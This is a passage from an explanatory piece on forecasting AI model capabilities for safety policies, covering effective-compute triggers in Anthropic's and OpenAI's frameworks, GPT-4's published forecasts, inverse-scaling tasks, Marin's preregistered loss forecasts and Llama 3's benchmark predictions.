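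Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what a safety team wants to know, but they are less suitable for calculating effective compute. A study of 46 tasks by Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that many don't improve smoothly with scale. If the reference method's score rises, falls and rises again, several amounts of compute correspond to the same score, so a model with that score has several values of effective compute. If the score stays flat over a wide range of compute, it can't be used to distinguish a small increase in compute from a large one. And once the reference method gets everything right, the benchmark can't measure how much better another model is.

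### Safety margins between tests

A developer could reply that it doesn't need an exact figure in advance. It can start with an estimate from small runs, replace it with measurements of the unfinished model during training, and leave a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong.

Anthropic designed its first policy more or less this way. It wanted its tests to start giving warnings 6x in effective compute before a model became dangerous, a buffer larger than the 4x interval between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the tests should start to give warnings at 10^26. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below 10^26 and sees no warning, then tests it again just below 4 × 10^26 and sees one. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, a margin that was meant to let training continue during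 testing. If the run took 60 days to reach the second test, it would use up that margin in about another 30.

By Anthropic's later estimates, the 6x buffer was large enough, though not by much. If post-training improvements are worth 3x a year, they are worth 1.3x in three months. A model just short of both triggers, at almost 4x and almost three months since the last test, could therefore have improved by 4 × 1.3 ≈ 5.3x. With the six-month limit that Anthropic adopted later, the worst case would be 4 × 1.7 ≈ 6.9x, which exceeds the old buffer.

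Sudden gains are harder for the buffer to cover, because a company that discovers a better post-training technique can apply it to an existing model within weeks. Heim and Koessler cited a 5- to 20-fold range for gains from post-training, and most of that range is larger than the buffer.

Measurement errors also use up the margin. In the worked example, lowering the loss by 0.01 raised the multiplier 1.7-fold, more than the spare factor of 1.5. This matters less if the company makes the same error at both tests, since the trigger depends only on the ratio between two values of effective compute. But the error probably grows as the company extrapolates the reference curve further, so it won't cancel out completely.

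Testing an unfinished model replaces a forecast with a measurement, but it can still make the model look weaker than it will be. Developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. An unfinished model has also had no post-training. Anthropic therefore promised to fine-tune its unfinished models before testing them and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining difference.

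All of this assumes that the tests give a warning when a model has a sixth of the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous. To design such a test, a developer has to know what a model can do at that point. For the ability to act autonomously, Anthropic settled this by judgement. It planned to use tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and treat passing half of the tasks as a warning. It called this threshold conservative but didn't show that it corresponded to a 6x margin in effective compute.

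A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer. It couldn't make "confident buffer predictions" with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step, an omission that would delay a warning. This is the company's account of its own tests, but it is more credible because it admits to missing the company's own standard.

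A provisional estimate of effective compute is good enough for deciding when to test, because if it is too high, the company just tests a few weeks early and loses some staff time. But it isn't good enough to justify skipping a test, because an estimate that is too low could leave a dangerous model untested, and nobody has shown how large a safety margin would prevent that.

The companies also gave forecasts some role. Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the model's abilities and its chance of reaching the next safety level. These forecasts would inform executives and the board but would not be binding. OpenAI's written policy went further, applying its limits on deployment and development to models OpenAI forecast to reach a given risk level as well as to models that had reached it. In one of the policy's examples, staff discover a better prompting method and project that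 a model still in training will reach "critical" cyber abilities within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the model until it has enough safeguards.

### What later versions kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024. It kept the 4x trigger but extended the three-month limit to six months, because testing so often had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. It removed the 6x buffer on the grounds that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, Anthropic asked staff for informal forecasts of how much better the model would do in the next round of tests. If a model fell just short of a danger threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

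The 4x trigger mattered less after this change. At the average pace of 2018 to 2024, pretraining gains would take 6.7 months to reach 4x, so the six-month limit would usually have come first. The effective compute threshold was then mainly a safeguard against unusually large jumps.

Effective compute had a second use in the 2025 version. Anthropic wanted much stronger security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research, which it defined as fitting two years of normal progress into one. At the normal growth rate of 35x a year, this meant that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would increase roughly 1,000x within twelve months.

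In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its framework with a new *Preparedness Framework*, which applies to any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any smaller update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. An internal group of senior staff decides unclear cases. OpenAI explained that it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, which were possible because advances in reasoning could now produce new abilities with less training. The same advances weaken any trigger based on pretraining. OpenAI deals with the EU's legal threshold in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

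Anthropic dropped its 4x trigger in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that the danger thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and didn't mention effective compute. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported to find out more also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A more precise testing schedule would not have solved this, because the company already knew when to test but couldn't interpret the results.

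The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, which drew far more attention than the loss of the 4x trigger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger very costly measures. They also worry that the new policy still relies largely on the company's own reporting. The 4x trigger had the same weakness, because outsiders would have needed Anthropic's reference curve and the new model's loss to check whether a test was due.

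By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made little use of effective compute. Under the policy, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The threshold for automated AI research now refers to a doubling in the rate of progress of AI's overall capabilities, with no figure for effective compute. A footnote still uses effective compute as an illustration. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9x, and doubling the rate of progress would make it about 81x. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult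 to operationalize".

A fixed schedule is much easier to follow than a measurement of effective compute, and anyone can check whether a report came out on time. At the old average of 35x a year, six months of progress is about 5.9x, almost the same as the buffer Anthropic gave up. But a fixed interval allows more change between reports when progress speeds up. In the footnote's example, six months brings a 3x increase in a normal year and a 9x increase once the rate of progress has doubled. The company would then depend on someone noticing early that a new model was "significantly more capable", which the policy doesn't define with a number.

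## The forecasts OpenAI made for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of an AI model's abilities is slightly older than these policies. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared two predictions with the results, one for the model's loss and one for how often it would write working programs. Both results were very close to the predicted curves. The model is long obsolete, but researchers still cite the report when they discuss how predictable AI is.

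OpenAI made these forecasts because trying many different settings at full size was impractical. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, explains that the company spent two years rebuilding its training system and trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run", which exposed some bugs. GPT-4 was then the first large model whose training performance OpenAI could accurately predict. The forecasts were partly a check on the system, because a loss well above the forecast would have suggested that something had gone wrong in training.

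### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted this formula to the losses of smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and c corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula. The term aC^b is the removable loss, which shrinks as C grows because b is negative. This single term can replace Chinchilla's two separate penalties if the developer divides compute between parameters and data by the same rule at every size.

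The smaller models used at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's compute. Over such a distance, a small error in b matters a great deal. Suppose that b is −0.10 and that the largest of the small models has 1.0 of removable loss left. With 10,000 times the compute, 10,000^−0.10 ≈ 0.40 would remain. If b were really −0.09, 0.44 would remain. The error of 0.04 is two thirds of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla on the Chinchilla formula's scale. (These values are made up, since OpenAI didn't publish its own.)

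OpenAI measured the loss on its internal codebase because the dataset was large and convenient. It chose loss because loss is less noisy than other measures. OpenAI had kept the code out of the training data, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised it, which makes the test fairer. But a forecast for code doesn't measure how well the model will predict legal or medical text.

OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results. The timing matters because Kaplan and colleagues had shown that the final loss of a run can be roughly predicted from the early part of its loss curve.

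### The coding forecast and the log pass rate

For the second forecast, OpenAI used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced it, explains that each problem comes with a description of a Python function and an average of 7.7 automatic tests. A model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so each problem has a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over a set of problems P, and fitted

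−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^−k

where E_P means the average over P, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is 0 if the model always passes and grows as the pass rate falls.

Accuracy itself is harder to fit with such a formula because it often rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple power law can't follow this S shape, but a power law for the logarithm of accuracy can. The logarithm is also closer to what training improves. The probability of writing a particular program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum of the same terms that make up the loss. The logarithm of accuracy matches the loss only loosely, though, because many different programs can pass the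 same tests.

As an example, take one problem for which every tenfold increase in compute halves the negative log pass rate (k ≈ 0.30):

| Compute as a share of the full run | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate | Passes more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 6.4 | 0.2% | No |
| 1/10,000 | 3.2 | 4% | No |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6 | 20% | No |
| 1/100 | 0.8 | 45% | No |
| 1/10 | 0.4 | 67% | Yes |
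| 1 | 0.2 | 82% | Yes |

Suppose a developer has trained only the three smallest models. If it counts a problem as solved when the model passes more than half the time, all three models fail and it has nothing to extrapolate. But it can extrapolate from the logarithms, which are 6.4, 3.2 and 1.6. Three more halvings give 0.2, or a pass rate of 82%. The model improves steadily between a hundredth and a tenth of the full compute, and its pass rate crosses 50% along the way. On a benchmark with many problems of similar difficulty, the model would cross that line on most of them at about the same time, so its score would rise sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that many explanations of apparently "emergent" abilities are based on this mechanism.

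Changing the measure doesn't smooth out every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with continuous measures on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, and still found that performance improved sharply only after the loss fell below a certain point. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that such tests are hard to predict partly because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer only with the listed alternatives, the share fell to 40%, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship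 further. HumanEval has no listed wrong answers, which may have made it easier to forecast.

A forecast of the mean log pass rate also doesn't give the benchmark score. A model that passes each of two problems 50% of the time has the same average pass rate as a model that passes one 99% of the time and the other 1%. But their mean logs correspond to pass rates of 50% for the first model and 10% for the second. The report contains no forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score, which was 67%, up from 48% for GPT-3.5.

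### The problems OpenAI left out

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Checking this takes a lot of sampling, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row.

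OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then predicted GPT-4's performance on each group by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report's chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other five groups did "almost as well". The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

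The miss on the easy problems may have been small. OpenAI's formula assumes that pass rates approach 100%, but a few ambiguous problems or faulty tests would keep even an excellent model below that. If the forecast was 99% and the result 95%, the negative log pass rate would be about five times the forecast value, even though the pass rate was only four percentage points lower. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula with a maximum below 100% to allow for flawed questions.

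A bigger limitation is that OpenAI reported no forecast for the 15 missing problems, which make up 9% of the benchmark. The method needs smaller models to succeed at least occasionally, so it can't predict an ability that none of them has shown. A safety team worried about new dangerous abilities would most want a forecast in that situation.

OpenAI estimated that 25% of HumanEval's problems had also leaked into GPT-4's training data, but leaving them out lowered the model's score only from 67.0% to 65.6%.

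### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's example of an ability that remained hard to predict was a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest ran from June 27 to October 27, 2022, according to the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and that 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many of the tasks didn't show convincingly enough that failure would matter in the real world.

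An anonymous entrant called "The Floating Droid" submitted the task, Hindsight Neglect. The model reads ten short stories about people who take a bet, each followed by the correct answer to whether they made the right decision. In all ten, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The last story breaks the pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The expected value of the bet is

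0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70,

so David made the wrong decision and got lucky. In a check by crowd workers, every answer matched the official one.

Small models guessed and were right about half the time. Larger models learned that anyone who wins has decided well, a simpler rule that fits all ten examples, so they got the last question wrong more than half the time. McKenzie and colleagues saw accuracy drop below 50% at around 10^22 FLOP. Accuracy also fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a very poor score.

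Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) had already found such reversals in PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they reported that performance on six of the 11 winning tasks first fell and then rose again with scale. They suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it and do the real task. They called this hypothesis speculative, and forecasters can't use it to predict how large a model has to be before its score recovers.

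Not every trend reversed. In Memo Trap, another winning task, the model has to complete a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. A forecaster who expected the trends on Hindsight Neglect and Memo Trap both to continue, or both to reverse, would have been wrong about one of them.

Different data or post-training, as well as scale, may have contributed to GPT-4's perfect score. McKenzie and colleagues weren't sure that GPT-4 belonged in the same series as its predecessors, or whether the tested version had been through reinforcement learning. The result also isn't a failed forecast, because OpenAI had little chance to register a prediction for this task. The contest's first round closed on August 27, 2022, the same month GPT-4 finished training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025)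 later tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the same task, and most got nearly everything right.

### The exam results

GPT-4 became known to the public mainly for its exam results. On a simulated version of the bar exam that American lawyers have to pass, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. The report contains no forecast for this or any other exam, or for the MMLU benchmark, where GPT-3.5 scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 86%.

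OpenAI's method for forecasting coding performance would have been difficult to apply to the bar exam. The exam includes essays, which automatic tests can't grade, and a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would probably have written essays too poor to be worth marking. Post-training was a lesser obstacle, since reinforcement learning only raised the base model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used from 73.7% to 74.0%.

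Percentiles also made the improvement look more sudden. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 on the bar exam and GPT-4 scored 298, an increase of 40%. But most human candidates score between the two, so GPT-4 ranked about 80 percentile points higher. On some other exams, GPT-4 barely improved. Its grade in AP English Literature stayed at 2 out of 5, although its grade in AP Calculus BC, an advanced high-school course, rose from 1 to 4.

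### What outsiders could check

OpenAI says it made both published forecasts before it knew the results. It says it registered the HumanEval forecasts before training was complete and based them only on information from before the run. But it published both forecasts in March 2023, about seven months after training ended, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's statements about when it made them.

They also have to take its word for most of the details. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method. The charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the report gives neither the fitted constants nor the size of the errors. Nobody outside could repeat the loss test, because the code was private. HumanEval is public, but OpenAI ran its benchmarks on the base model and sold access to a post-trained one. Without the smaller models'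 results, outsiders couldn't refit the curve either. (GPT-4 also appears in the longer record of losses that OpenAI published in 2026.)

OpenAI may also have published only its best results. It claimed to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, but didn't disclose how many forecasts it had registered. Two accurate forecasts would be much less impressive out of twenty than out of two. The HumanEval result is more convincing in this respect, because OpenAI accounted for all six groups and admitted a miss, but it showed the curve only for a group in which it could measure several smaller models accurately.

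Later research makes the coding forecast more believable. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) also predicted HumanEval results from smaller models, though less accurately for one of its two model series. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, fitted a power law directly to benchmark scores, without the intermediate step that Meta used for Llama 3. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They released their data, so others can check the results. Their extrapolation is far shorter than OpenAI's 1,000 times, so it supports the general approach more than it confirms the accuracy OpenAI reported.

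The report is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared developer can predict a model's loss and its success on tasks that smaller models sometimes complete. It is much weaker evidence that developers will have advance warning of new abilities. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would aim to do the same. If forecasts are registered privately, however, outsiders cannot confirm when they were made. Marin, an open research project, later avoided this problem by publishing a loss forecast before its run.

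## Marin's loss forecast published before the run

Marin began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit that wants academic researchers to have AI close to the frontier. Its team works in public, so anyone can read the code and data recipes and watch the loss fall during a large run. In spring 2026 the team also published a forecast of a run's final loss before launching it. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the forecast was 2.252, that the run had launched about a month earlier, and that the final loss was lower than forecast.

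### Marin's forecasts and results

The model is a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Training it on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × (1.6 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 10^23 FLOP, about 1/400 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast, so it was between 2.23 and 2.252.

Marin had already made a similar forecast for Delphi, a family of "dense" models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. At each of several compute budgets, starting from 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the team trained models of different sizes to find which size gave the lowest loss. It then fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and used it to predict the final loss of the largest. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of the smaller models, the forecast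 used 300 times less compute than the largest run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

| Run | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Final loss against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion (all) | 600 billion | 9 × 10^22 | Within 0.2% |
| 129B | 129 billion (16 billion) | 1 trillion | 1 × 10^23 | Better, by less than 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Within 1% |

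How good a 1% error is depends on how much the loss falls between the small runs and the large one. Under the Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase in compute up to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss from 2.45 to 2.01, so 1% is only about a twentieth of the improvement. The error looks larger in terms of compute, because lowering the loss by another 1% at that point would take about 1.5 times as much compute, and lowering it by 0.2% would take about 9% more.

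The 129B forecast was harder than the Delphi one in one respect, because the model's design was new. Hall reports that the design was 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips Marin used. By the Chinchilla formula, if the team had reused the Delphi curve, it would have forecast a loss about 4% too high. To get within 1%, the team also had to predict most of the new design's gain in compute efficiency.

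Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, describes Snowball as Marin's most successful pretraining run so far. It beat the older Marin 32B on benchmarks with a tenth of the compute. Its loss isn't directly comparable with the 129B model's, because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict.

Marin's largest forecast is for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The team launched the run in August 2026 and finished pretraining on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. The prediction was again extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. About two weeks in, Hall wrote that the run was in line with the predictions and going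 "almost boringly well".

### What publishing in advance rules out

There is no settled way to decide which small runs to include when fitting a scaling law, which formula to use or how to weight the points. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected results for 485 existing models because researchers had done so little work on the question. Suppose three reasonable fits predict losses of 2.21, 2.25 and 2.29, and the result is 2.24. A team that chooses its fit after seeing the result can find a good reason to prefer the second one, perhaps without noticing that the result influenced the choice. Marin couldn't do this because it had published its forecast of 2.252 before the run.

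Publishing forecasts in advance also makes it hard to report only the successes. Marin publicly registers a forecast for each big run and shows the training live, so outsiders can count its forecasts, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's for GPT-4, and would notice if a run failed.

Marin, however, chooses to build designs that are easy to forecast. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the 129B and Snowball runs had no sudden jumps in loss, and that a very different design would have given up this evidence of stability. It would have needed some larger advantage to be worth the risk. Sticking to a similar design was sensible for a team with a December deadline and one chance to use the chips, but it means Marin's record probably overstates how well a developer could forecast a run that uses riskier methods.

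An earlier Marin run, Marin 32B, was less orderly. The team largely scaled up the recipe for a model a quarter of the size. In its retrospective, Marin describes the plan as starting training, measuring a lot and making changes along the way. The loss became unstable at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the model's design to rescue the run. Hall still considers it "a pretty good model", but nobody could have forecast its loss from a formula for the original design.

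### Whether beating a forecast is an error

A lower loss than forecast is still an error, even if it pleases whoever funded the run. It should worry a safety team more than a higher loss would, because the model may be more capable than the one they prepared for. Marin's error on the 129B model was small, but it could be equivalent to up to about 1.5 times the compute budget. A company with a rule like Anthropic's old 4x trigger would want to know about an error of that size.

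A single result can't show whether the team was lucky or its method is biased. Two runs with the same recipe end at slightly different losses because they start from different random numbers. Marin trained several copies of its larger Delphi models with different random starts, so it can measure this variation. If its losses kept falling below its forecasts by more than this variation, it ought to lower the next forecast. Publishing a range, such as 2.23 to 2.27 with 90% probability, would also make clear beforehand what counts as a miss.

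For the 535B model, Open Athena called the prediction a "lower bound on performance" because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. Only a worse score would count against the prediction, which makes this a weaker test, since a cautious team can always set the bound low enough to be safe.

Changes during the run also make the result harder to interpret. Dial's chart of the training loss marks a new way for the chips to exchange data, two changes to the mix of training text and two increases in the length of text that the model processes at once. If the final score beats the prediction, part of the difference may come from these changes and part from an error in the original forecast. Paloma helps a little because its texts stay the same when the training data changes. The team could separate the two causes better by registering a new forecast at every major change.

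### Why loss forecasts miss

The two best-known scaling laws disagree on how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both grow roughly as C^0.5, a result known as the Chinchilla law. With 1,000 times as much compute, the best model under Kaplan's law would be about 155 times as big and trained on 6.5 times as much text, while under the Chinchilla law both would be about 32 times as large.

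Lourie and colleagues attribute the undertraining of several early language models to Kaplan's result. They cite later work that traced the contradiction to details of method, such as whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size. These details matter most in small models, which forecasters have to rely on.

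Tuning seems to matter more than the other details. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law. Tuning matters less for larger models. The share of random settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tunes its small models badly will therefore tend to overestimate the loss they can reach, fit too steep a curve, and forecast too low a loss for the big run.

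Even the Chinchilla formula had been fitted badly. In 2024, Epoch AI refitted it to data that its researchers had read off DeepMind's charts. They found that DeepMind's constants matched the data poorly, and that its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Epoch AI's version is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

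For Chinchilla, the original formula gives a loss of 1.94 and the refit gives 1.97. For a model with 1,000 times the compute and the same 20 tokens per parameter, the formulas give 1.78 and 1.86, respectively. The original formula's forecast is below 1.817, the lowest loss any model could reach according to the refit. That minimum is hard to estimate because none of the models in the data came near it.

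A small error in the exponent, like the one in the GPT-4 example, costs more the further a team extrapolates. Suppose that the largest small run has 0.76 of removable loss left, and that this part of the loss really falls as C^−0.15, but the team's fit gives C^−0.14:

| Increase in compute | Removable loss, exponent 0.15 | Removable loss, exponent 0.14 | Extra compute to close the gap, according to the fit |
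|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.538 | 0.551 | 18% |
| 100x | 0.381 | 0.399 | 39% |
| 1,000x | 0.270 | 0.289 | 64% |

After a 1,000-fold extrapolation, the forecast is too high by 0.019, or about 1% of the total loss if the floor is 1.69. An error of 0.01 in the exponent is therefore enough to use up Marin's whole margin. Larger test runs shorten the extrapolation. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive analysis of a later training stage on the Delphi models, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from the fit. The predictions for runs of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP then get worse, and the fit breaks down if readers remove too many.

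To find the best model size for a given compute budget, researchers often fit a parabola to the losses of several models and take its lowest point. The real curve is usually lopsided, so this method gives a slightly wrong size even with perfect data. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate that for Llama 3 this bias led to too small a model and wasted 6.5% of the training compute. That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as Marin's 535B run used. The bias would hardly have affected a loss forecast, though, because under the Chinchilla formula 6.5% more compute lowers the loss by less than 0.1% at that scale.

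Forecasts from scaling laws also depend on nothing breaking during training. In the month before the 535B launch, Marin's engineers used the new chips as much as they could to look for faults. One calculation error made the size of some parameters collapse about once in 10,000 steps, and only in a tenth of the runs. In another test, training looked fine until they raised one learning rate by 20%, after which the size of the model's updates showed increasingly large spikes. Either fault could have ruined a forecast if it had first appeared in the full run.

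### Forecasts during a run

Once training is under way, a developer can compare the loss with what it expected at that point. By then it is too late to change the model size, but the developer can still stop and repair a run that is going wrong. It is hard to know what the loss curve should look like, because a larger model starts at a different loss, trains for longer and ends at a lower loss.

In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues solved this at the chip company Cerebras by dividing the loss at every point by the run's final loss and plotting the result against the fraction of training completed. The rescaled curves roughly matched for models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, whose training compute varied 1,000-fold. Qiu and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier in 2025 for small models on tasks such as predicting chess moves.

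The curves match only if the models have the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same learning rate schedule. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, must also average its updates over the same fraction of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in tokens per parameter and in this fraction, and their curves don't match.

Suppose the shared curve is at 1.10 halfway through training and at 1.08 after 60%. A run with a loss of 2.42 at the halfway point should finish at 2.42 / 1.10 = 2.20. After 60% of training, its loss should be 2.20 × 1.08 ≈ 2.38. If it is still 2.42, the run has stopped improving too early, and the engineers should look for the cause. On the raw curve, the stall might look like ordinary noise.

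The final loss isn't known during training, so Bergsma and colleagues had to estimate it before they could divide by it. They chose the value that best aligned the run with their smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of the way through. In one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the rescaled curve showed a numerical fault well before the ordinary training loss did. The ordinary loss rose noticeably only after 90% of the run, when most of the compute had been used.

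This method can miss a fault that is present from the start. If the fault raises the loss by the same proportion throughout the run, the aligned curve still looks normal and only the final loss is higher. An independent forecast from smaller runs, like Marin's, would show that the loss is higher than expected.

A run can depart from the shared curve even when nothing has broken. Some of the larger models that Bergsma and colleagues trained on 234 tokens per parameter drifted from it late in training. Their loss on the training text fell unusually fast, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with the projections.

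To use this method, Marin would need a separate set of small runs for each of its large models. The largest Delphi model had 24 training tokens per active parameter, the 535B model had nearly 800 and Snowball had 5,000, so their curves should have different shapes. Changing the training data partway through a large run would also move the curve, and Marin would have to make the same change at the same stage of the small runs.

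## Llama 3 and the forecasting of benchmark scores

Marin forecast loss, but a developer can't tell from loss alone how many exam questions or programming problems a model will get right. Meta also tried to forecast benchmark scores for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a method that first predicts the model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers and then converts that loss into a score. Researchers have since tried similar methods on dozens of benchmarks, with errors ranging from less than one percentage point to more than ten.

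### Meta's two-step forecast

Meta demonstrated the method on ARC Challenge, the school science test:

1. It took small models trained on between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and measured their loss on the text of each correct answer. It fitted a linear relation between this loss and training compute, and extended it to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP planned for the large model.
2. It compared each model's accuracy with its loss on the correct answers and fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid. The loss predicted in the first step then gave a predicted accuracy.

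On a test with four options per question, the curve starts at about 25%, because a weak model that guesses gets about a quarter of the questions right no matter how high its loss is.

The first step extrapolated almost 4,000-fold in compute, as far as Meta's forecast of the ideal model size. For the second, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a 50th of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, so the S-curve needed much less extrapolation. A company without an earlier generation of large models couldn't have done this. Because Llama 2 was trained on different text, split into tokens in a different way, Meta also had to assume that the same loss would still correspond to the same accuracy.

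The forecast was slightly too low. Meta plotted it next to the result and called the method "quite accurate", but didn't give a figure for the error. It published the forecast together with the result, and only for ARC Challenge, so outsiders can't tell whether forecasts for other benchmarks were less accurate. ARC Challenge may also have been easy to forecast, because the finished model got almost every question right, and near the top of an S-curve even a sizeable error in the predicted loss changes the score very little.

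Meta used a similar method to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mix of text and predicted how a large model would do on that mix. This is easier than predicting a score, because the forecasts can all be too low by the same amount and still rank the best mix first.

### Model ladders

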